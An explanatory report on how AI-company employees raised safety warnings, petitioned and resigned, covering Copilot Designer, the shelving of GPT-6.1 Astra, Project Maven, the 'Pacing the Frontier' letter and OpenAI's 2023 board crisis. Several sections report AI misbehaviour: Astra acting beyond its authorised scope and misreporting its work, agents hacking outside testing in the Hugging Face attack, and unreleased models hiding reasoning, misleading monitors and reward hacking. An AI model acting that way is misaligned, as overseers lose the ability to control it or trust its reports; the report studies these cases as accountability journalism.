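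In March 2024 he sent his next warning to the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, and to Microsoft's board. He said that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's image generator, produced violent and sexual pictures even when users typed fairly innocent requests. He had urged Microsoft for three months to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. Since Microsoft had refused, he wanted it to at least warn users and change the app's rating on Android phones, which described it as suitable for everyone. Microsoft told CNBC that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for raising them.

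Within days of reporting on the letters, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones had complained about, but the product stayed online. Jones got a small part of what he had asked for. The timing suggests that Microsoft acted because of the publicity, though it may already have been working on the filters.

CNBC's reporters checked the March complaint by typing the same words into Copilot Designer, which anyone could do. An OpenAI employee who worries about the monitoring of an unreleased model can't give a journalist a way to check the concern without leaking secrets.

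### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the confirmation, and The Wall Street Journal gave the fullest account of the reasons.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that Astra fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. It sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, or used external tools when that was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, meaning it didn't always report its actions accurately. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that Astra did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which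 the Journal did not identify.

The model was better in one respect, as it was less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is complete. An agent that persists through obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are limits set on purpose. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," Jain said (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

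The published reports don't show whether a warning from staff changed leaders' minds. The Times attributes the decision to security concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, and Mint says that the safety team identified the problems, but neither describes a disagreement. Nobody has reported that an executive wanted to launch the model and backed down, or what part the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee played. Staff may have objected strongly, or everybody may have read the same poor test results and agreed. If everybody agreed, the shelving would show that poor test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it would be little evidence about dissent.

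The decision is still useful to compare with the monitoring e-mails. The safety team had results showing that the new model was worse than the old one. The two employees who wrote the e-mails were complaining that OpenAI wasn't collecting enough evidence, so they couldn't be expected to supply it. A company that acts only on test results will therefore tend to neglect warnings about gaps in its testing.

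OpenAI also had more reason to be careful by late September. It had paused training of its most advanced models, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face attack, and Altman had publicly backed a slower pace of development. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI less than holding back a first model of its kind would have, because its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already out. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI will investigate what went wrong and continue refining the underlying model, which could shape later versions of GPT-6.

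### The selection problem

These cases are a very poor sample of the warnings that staff give, because when an engineer points out a flaw and her manager fixes it, neither has a reason to tell the press. The cases therefore can't show that leaders usually reject warnings or that disaster usually follows, though they give that impression.

Leaders can seem less responsive to warnings than they are if reporters hear about rejected warnings more often than accepted ones. In a hypothetical example, staff at a developer give 1,000 warnings over several years, and their leaders act on 900 of them. If reporters hear about 1% of the warnings that leaders acted on and 20% of those they rejected, the public learns of 9 accepted warnings and 20 rejected ones. Leaders would have rejected the warning in more than two-thirds of the publicly known cases, even though they acted on 90% of all warnings.

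Free Press Journal calls the shelving of Astra a rare case of a major developer holding back a model on safety grounds. The public rarely hears of such cases. Kolter's testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had requested two delays came out because Elon Musk had sued Altman, and there may have been other delays that were never made public.

The rejected warnings that become public are also a skewed sample. Reporters look for old e-mails after an accident, so a rejected warning usually goes unreported if nothing bad happens. This makes the staff who give warnings look more prescient than they are. It also hides reckless decisions that turned out well by luck, since a 10% chance of disaster means no disaster nine times out of ten. The Tumbler Ridge case would look different if OpenAI disclosed how many similar accounts its staff had argued over that year, and how many of those users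 went on to hurt anyone.

Heeding a warning could have prevented a later accident only if the warning was about what went wrong and the action it called for could have stopped it. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, treats the monitoring e-mails as conclusive. He argues that OpenAI's management should be replaced and predicts that the Times' headline will be "Exhibit One" if someone sues. The e-mails were about the right subject, but given what happened to the alert of June 27, it is much less certain that granting the request would have protected Hugging Face.

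A better way to judge leaders is by what they knew and the reason they gave, because neither depends on the outcome. According to the Times, two employees asked whether OpenAI was monitoring its models well enough to be safe, and executives replied that the company had a release date to meet. Unless the executives said more than the Times reported, that would have been a bad answer even if the agents had never left their test environment. Although the outcome was far worse, the leaders who decided against calling the police in 2025 have a better defence, because they applied a stated standard to evidence that their own reviewers disagreed about.

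## What have petitions and public resignations changed?

When leaders reject a warning, employees can seek support from colleagues, or leave and tell the public why. The best-known precedent in the AI industry is a 2018 protest at Google, in which employees did both.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google signed a contract for it in September 2017, which journalists revealed the following March. By early April, according to The Washington Times (2018), more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and enforce a public policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". According to the Software Ethics Casebook, the number of signatures later reached nearly 4,000, and about a dozen people resigned.

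On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse. Wakabayashi and Shane (2018), in *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees*, reported that Google hoped to prevent a rebellion. The evidence that the protest caused the decision is fairly good, because Google gave up something it wanted. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) describes the contract as part of a major push by Greene to sell cloud services to the government.

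The staff still got less than they had asked for. Google planned to keep working on Maven until March 2019, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not committed to refusing other military AI contracts. The AI principles Google published in June 2018 ruled out weapons but not all military work. In February 2025, it removed the ban on weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors.

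In early 2026 Google employees petitioned about military AI again. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* said OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Hundreds of employees at the two companies signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse as well, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

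The gains of 2018 didn't last, perhaps partly because the pressure behind them faded. The Week's *Silicon Valley* relays a New York Times account in which tech workers grew quieter as executives cracked down on political views at work. Their activism revived in early 2026, after federal agents shot and killed a protester in Minneapolis.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop tools to control the pace of AI development, but did not ask for a pause. They wanted governments to be able to slow the whole industry later, because competitive pressure discourages any one company from slowing down alone.

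The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of whom withheld their names, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nearly all the signatories worked at four companies.

| Company | Signatories on July 28 | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | — |

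The percentages come from Andrew Trask, quoted by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Trask divided a slightly later count of signatories by the number of employees on LinkedIn, so the figures are rough. Google's is probably too high, because he seems to have counted only Google DeepMind's staff, while the signatories came from across Google.

The letter was an odd act of dissent because many of the people in charge agreed with it. Amodei signed, along with several of Anthropic's other co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because the letter asked the government to act, a chief executive could support it without changing anything at his own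 company. But supporting it publicly committed leaders to the view that the world might need to slow AI down, which their employees could later quote back to them.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, called the letter "softpedaling". He pointed out that a phrase like "emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign the same request without agreeing on how large the danger was. But nobody can tell from the list how many signatories would support an actual slowdown. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, supported the idea but warned that a bad implementation could make things worse, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*.

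The letter did win some political support. A week later, New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). He cited the warnings from people who build AI, but also the recent hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which would have alarmed lawmakers even without the letter.

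### Four resignations

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's research on safeguards until he resigned in February 2026. In his public letter he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He did not name a decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so the company had nothing specific to defend or correct.

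Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. In an essay for The New York Times, she called people's conversations with ChatGPT an "archive of human candor". She feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to influence users in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". OpenAI had said earlier that it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue, but it did not respond to Scripps News about her essay.

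Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 had the most visible effect on other staff. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI and had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times, incidents like the Hugging Face attack had added to his fear that developers' control was not keeping up with their models. He said the feeling built up gradually until "eventually it kind of snapped".

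One Anthropic employee wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Others supported him under their own names while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger posted about extinction, OpenAI safety researcher Julie Steele said AI companies needed to "slow down", and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was "worried that AI will kill us all". All three had signed the July letter, which mentioned neither extinction nor an immediate slowdown. Coxon's resignation seems to have made it easier for them to say publicly what the letter had left vague.

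David Robinson resigned from OpenAI about three weeks later. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*. In an essay in The Atlantic, he objected to the company's culture, especially "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appear. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's report, quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures are growing with the models.

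Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one human error can't cause a disaster. He wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience making aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted new science that would let developers know how a model will behave when nobody is watching, before they build much more capable ones, according to Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*.

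OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was improving its monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports that reply. But the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so holding back a release wouldn't have prevented it.

### Which changes can staff claim?

Researchers and other employees claim some credit for changes in OpenAI's politics during 2026. In most cases, staff objected before the company acted, but it was also under other pressure to make the same changes.

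Greg Brockman's cancelled donation is one of the better examples of apparent staff influence, because the researchers criticised that political group in particular. He had also supported the group before, since Curi describes the cancelled gift as "another" $25 million. But OpenAI was already moving towards working with lawmakers, and another large gift to a pro-AI political group would have fitted badly with that even if his researchers hadn't complained.

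The case is weaker for the state bills. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits. A company that expects a bill to pass can gain goodwill, and perhaps some say over the details, by supporting it late. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable after a political backlash and a series of safety incidents, and were trying to shape it in their favour.

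In New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of state safety laws explained the new urgency by citing reports of AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests and hacked companies. OpenAI's spokesperson attributed the company's own shift to how quickly its technology was advancing.

It is unclear whether staff affected Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon. "We Will Not Be Divided" can't explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands, because Google and OpenAI employees signed the letter after the refusal. They were trying to stop the government from playing the companies off against each other, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal. That would be evidence of influence, since the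 company wanted the deal, but she doesn't say what the researchers did or which terms changed as a result.

The chief executives' calls to slow down are the most prominent of the claimed effects, and their order is well documented:

- On June 4 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let the world pause AI development in a coordinated way.
- On July 21 OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Altman later said that the industry might have to pace development.
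- On July 28 employees published "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei signed.
- On September 8 Coxon resigned, and staff at several companies urged their leaders to pause.
- On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed.

Amodei published four days after Coxon and his colleagues protested, but his company had called for a way to pause three months earlier. The protest more plausibly affected when he published and how strongly he put his view than changed his mind. Altman told an employee meeting the same week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, so he evidently thought his staff wanted to hear it, though he had already said in July that he saw a need to pace development.

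The staff also got less than they asked for. They wanted their companies to pause, but the executives endorsed a slowdown that depended on other companies and governments. The executives had some grounds for this, since the companies feared that an agreement among themselves to slow down would raise antitrust concerns, according to The Irish Times. Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "hoax", and both companies continued to develop more powerful models, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. After Anthropic's stock market debut in November, Amodei said that rapid development and safety don't necessarily conflict, though he promised not to speed up training until he was confident that humans would stay in control.

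When OpenAI paused training in July, Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced it to. The stated cause of the slowdown was therefore an incident rather than a petition.

Staff could still influence the response, because executives frightened by an incident may not know which bill to support or which donation to cancel. Employees who had been asking for those things were ready with an answer. Some of the better evidence for their influence is a complaint from a source close to the Trump administration, who told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. The source had no reason to flatter the researchers, though perhaps some reason to make the company look weak. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner.

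The Maven protest remains a clearer success, even though Google later reversed part of what the protest won. In 2018 employees made Google give up business it was pursuing, when no accident or new law was pushing it to do so. In 2026 many of the changes staff asked for also suited companies facing angry voters and nervous lawmakers, so it is much harder to tell how much the staff achieved.

### The November dispute over unreleased models

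On November 24, 2026, Axios reported that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release. It cited more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these sources said some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources also said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests.

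The concern is partly about how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts a task and earns rewards for success. Business Today's *Stop training new models* explains that a more capable model can find more ways to get the reward without doing the task properly, including by bypassing safety restrictions. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes down while it works, but that doesn't help much if the model writes what they want to read.

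Some of the employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* also reports a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that multiple employees feared executives would choose profits over safety and had become "out of touch" with how severe the risks were.

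OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and it had already delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Anthropic thereby conceded an important point to its worried staff, because a company can lose control of a model during testing even if it refuses to release it. Neither company agreed to stop training.

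Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small number compared with the roughly 16,000 people who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic in July, by Trask's LinkedIn count, and people familiar with internal discussions may not all be employees. The report is therefore good evidence that this argument is going on, but it doesn't reliably show how many people are on each side. At least one part of the report doesn't depend on anonymous sources. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had said in September that models were getting better at recognising when people were watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine.

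Within days, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called waiting until next year to act "absolutely indefensible". In premarket trading on the day of the report, Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price for the first time, but nobody has shown that the report caused the fall.

### Signing or leaving

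Employees who sign a petition can keep working on the problem. They see new test results, can file a concern, and may be present when someone decides on the next launch. A petition's force depends on how many people sign it, how hard they would be to replace, and what they might do if their leaders refuse. "Pacing the Frontier" contained no threat, unlike the 2023 letter in which OpenAI's staff told their board they might leave.

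Seeking many signatures also limits what a letter can say, because the organisers have to find words that everyone can accept. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote in his own comment that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A letter saying that would surely have had fewer signatures, and probably fewer from executives.

Someone who resigns can speak without anyone else's agreement and be as blunt as she likes, as long as she doesn't reveal confidential information. Giving up a salary and perhaps unvested equity makes her sincerity easier to believe, though people may still suspect her motives. Robinson acknowledged in his essay that he had hired a public relations firm, but said the decision to speak out was his alone.

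The main disadvantage of leaving is that a former employee's knowledge goes out of date. Robinson can describe how OpenAI prepared for a dozen launches, but he won't see the evidence for the next one. OpenAI has also lost a critic who used to write its launch reports. Public resignations may also lose their effect as they become more common. Robinson wrote that his had become "something of a cliché".

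Coxon's resignation had more effect than most because people still working at the companies vouched for what he said. An executive can dismiss a former employee as bitter or badly informed, but it is harder to dismiss current staff who have seen the latest models and agree with him. Petitions and public resignations therefore seem to work better together, and Google's employees also combined them in 2018.

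Staying can also be frustrating. Robinson wrote that perhaps he should have stayed and fought to change OpenAI's staffing and culture, but that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider such changes. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come largely from outside the company.

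## What happened when OpenAI's staff opposed its board in 2023?

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023. Employees responded with a mass letter and a threat to leave, methods similar to those Google's employees had used against their chief executive in 2018. This time, employees were opposing the board, whose job was to oversee the chief executive. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had lost or given up their seats.

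### The board's power over Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., governed all of OpenAI, including the for-profit business that sold ChatGPT. Its directors had to serve its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work at least as well as people) benefits all of humanity. When it announced Altman's removal, OpenAI (2023) noted that most of the directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

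David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, spoke about the duties of such a board at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important responsibilities, and that it may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000. But OpenAI's own investigators had already accepted that the board had the power to dismiss Altman.

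A majority of the directors could remove a fellow director without notice or a formal meeting. Three directors left during 2023, leaving six: Altman; Greg Brockman, the chairman and president; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three independents. The independents were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a copy of his sworn testimony from October 2025.

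### What senior staff told the board

Altman's removal began as an unusually successful case of internal escalation. Toner testified that it started when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The independent directors then asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. It opened with the claim that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

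Sutskever used a form of disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak, and he didn't send the memo to Altman. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". OpenAI didn't have an anonymous hotline yet, but it would have been little help to Sutskever, a director who was already talking to the board.

Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. She had first appealed to Altman directly. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field) recounts that in September 2022 she wrote a list of complaints about his management, which she apparently shared with him. She complained of "constant panic" and shifting priorities, and asked him to raise his concerns with her directly. Four months after the crisis, Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, revealed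 that she had also gone to the board.

One of Murati's allegations was about safety. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model could skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed risky releases. Peters, another reporter at The Verge, writes that when a lawyer asked whether Altman's statement was true, Murati answered "No". But she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related".

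The directors had their own complaints about Altman. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, according to Robertson and Lopatto, and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She also said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund (Fortune, 2024). McCauley testified about "repeated crisis events" and said the board doubted it could trust what Altman told it. Altman disagreed with all of them in court and called himself honest and trustworthy.

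Four former colleagues testified under oath that Altman had misled people, which is better evidence than the unnamed sources behind many accounts of dissent at AI developers. The four still had personal interests. Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the dispute, and Sutskever now runs a competitor. But he also holds about $7 billion in OpenAI shares, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he had a large financial reason not to damage the company.

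The memo's main weakness was that Sutskever had checked little of it. He repeated Murati's account of the safety review without asking Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported, and he admitted he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. He also passed on her claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, whom Sutskever didn't ask either. In the memo, he suggested people the directors could question, but he didn't recall any discussion of questioning them. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

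### Five days in November

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman the next day, minutes before the document took effect. They then published a short statement saying, without examples, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work.

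The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research. McCauley testified that directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". This testimony is second-hand, but it suggests that staff were hearing a vivid account from the two men and very little from the board.

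Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, and the directors discussed it with him. The directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a proposal to merge the two companies and put Anthropic in charge. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered Toner as the director who most supported it. He did not know which company had approached the other. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

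OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure these weren't among them. Fortune (2023) reported Toner saying that a lawyer for OpenAI warned her that she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign immediately. She thought her duty was to the mission.

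On Sunday the board said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati told Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that she was "not putting [her] name on this". That night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and Nadella offered jobs there to all of OpenAI's staff. The employees then sent the board a letter threatening to quit and join that group unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. They wrote that the way the board had removed Altman and Brockman "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". The usual count is that 745 of about 770 employees signed, or 97%, though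 Field says more than 750 did.

Murati was the first to sign the staff letter, and Sutskever also signed. He later testified that "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", according to The Logic. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal.

The two sides settled on November 21. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also came back, but neither regained his board seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a member. Altman also agreed to an investigation into the events that led to his removal.

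### Why the threat worked

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make anyone work for his successor. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the directors would still have controlled OpenAI, but it would have had almost no employees. California Insider quotes Altman as saying on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own.

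Microsoft's offer made it much less risky for OpenAI's staff to threaten to resign. Employees who make that threat usually have to find new jobs separately, and each fears being the only one to go. OpenAI's staff could expect to move together, to a company that could pay them and already supplied their computing power. Murati's signature also made it easier for others to sign. She had been their chief executive until the night before, so signing hardly felt like defying management.

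Employees also had a financial reason to sign. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale at risk. An employee with, say, $2 million in shares was perhaps weeks from being able to sell them, and might get nothing if the company collapsed. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

The board's silence about its reasons may have mattered most. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He called the dismissal "amateur city". The directors may have been protecting their sources, since giving an example could have exposed Murati or someone who had confided in her. But staff then had to decide whether to back a chief executive they knew without being able to examine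 the accusation against him.

Murati was part of that silence. She had supplied much of the directors' evidence, and she knew why they had acted, because she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons" for his removal. Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the board had been a significant factor, and that Murati was waiting for the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*, from the news aggregator Particle, reports that Murati said she backed Altman because she thought the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart. She could consistently believe that Altman had misled her and that losing him would be worse, but most of the people who signed below her name didn't know she believed he had misled her.

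The size of the majority is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Hardly any of the 745 signatories had seen the memo, so their signatures did not represent 745 separate judgements about Altman's honesty. Once most of a company has signed, the remaining employees also have to consider what working there will be like if they don't. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman.

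### What the law firm found

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not a full report.

WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board had caused the dismissal, and that the board's first statement accurately described its reasons. The firm said the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and had not expected to destabilise the company. But they had moved too quickly for a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that his conduct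 "did not mandate removal".

The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman. The old board could still have been justified in dismissing Altman, despite the finding that his conduct did not require it, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts. The summary leaves open whether Altman had misled the directors.

The finding about safety also needs qualifying. Toner herself said in 2023 that the dismissal was about trust rather than AI safety. But one of the alleged lies was about whether a model needed a safety review, and a board can do little about safety if it can't believe its chief executive.

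Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the settlement that brought Altman back, so a finding that he should have stayed out would have been awkward for them. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation. The trial of Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether Altman had been honest. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

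### Did the staff correct the board or disable it?

The staff had a good case against the way the board acted. The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, without hearing from him and on evidence that its main author hadn't verified. It gave employees one sentence of explanation. WilmerHale later confirmed most of these faults. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman gone, testified that the board was inexperienced and had rushed. He also thought it had received poor legal advice.

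The staff had no obvious alternative to a revolt. OpenAI's board ran a nonprofit, so no shareholders could vote the directors out, and the directors chose their own successors. If a board like that makes a terrible mistake, employees may be the only people able to correct it quickly. The staff could also argue that they were serving the mission, because bringing Altman back avoided moving OpenAI's researchers to Microsoft, which would have put the technology under an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it.

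This last argument is partly circular, because the staff themselves had threatened to move to Microsoft. Customers and investors might have left anyway, but the board faced destruction largely because of that threat.

The case against the staff is that employees with shares to sell, supported by OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft, forced out the directors who were supposed to have the final say. OpenAI had given that power to people with no financial interest in the company so that they could act against its commercial interests when the mission required it. Microsoft also discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned. Nadella said these were only suggestions, but his group vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later joined.

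Many employees admired Altman, and some probably would have signed the letter without a financial stake, so having one doesn't prove a selfish motive. But it does make their judgement a poor replacement for that of directors whom OpenAI had deliberately kept free of such interests. The employees also demanded much more than their complaint about the process required. They could have asked OpenAI to suspend Altman's dismissal, give the evidence to an independent investigator and add new directors to the existing board. Instead they demanded that every director who had heard the evidence resign. The settlement kept only D'Angelo from that board and reinstated Altman before anyone had investigated him.

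The staff were right to insist on reasons and a fair hearing, but their demand that the whole board resign was much harder to justify. They went beyond contesting a decision and removed most of the people entitled to make it. The directors share the blame because they gave the staff so little reason to trust them.

The board's hardest problem was whether to act in secret. Asking Altman for his side first would have been fairer to him and might have revealed errors in the memo. But it would also have given him time to organise, which Sutskever feared, and the following days showed that Altman could do so very quickly. The directors might have done better to question more witnesses quietly and secure Murati's public support before they acted. Toner testified that Murati, whose support the board needed most, was reluctant to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize"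 its decision, which was a warning that she wasn't committed to the board's side.

### The board that followed

The new board was bigger and more experienced in running large organisations. In March 2024 it added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Altman regained his seat at the same time, but the nonprofit kept its legal power to dismiss him. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up a committee on the company's mission and created the anonymous hotline that OpenAI's staff use today.

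Rosie Campbell, who worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep future models under human control. Late that year, the company told Campbell's AGI Readiness team that it would be dissolved too. Nobody has shown that the old board would have prevented either decision.

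Taylor told the court in 2026 that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". If so, the new directors have the reliable information that the old ones said they lacked. But they also know what happened to the previous board when it tried to dismiss Altman, and a director who came to doubt him would have to expect the staff to take his side again.

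## Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers in 2026, and what is disputed?

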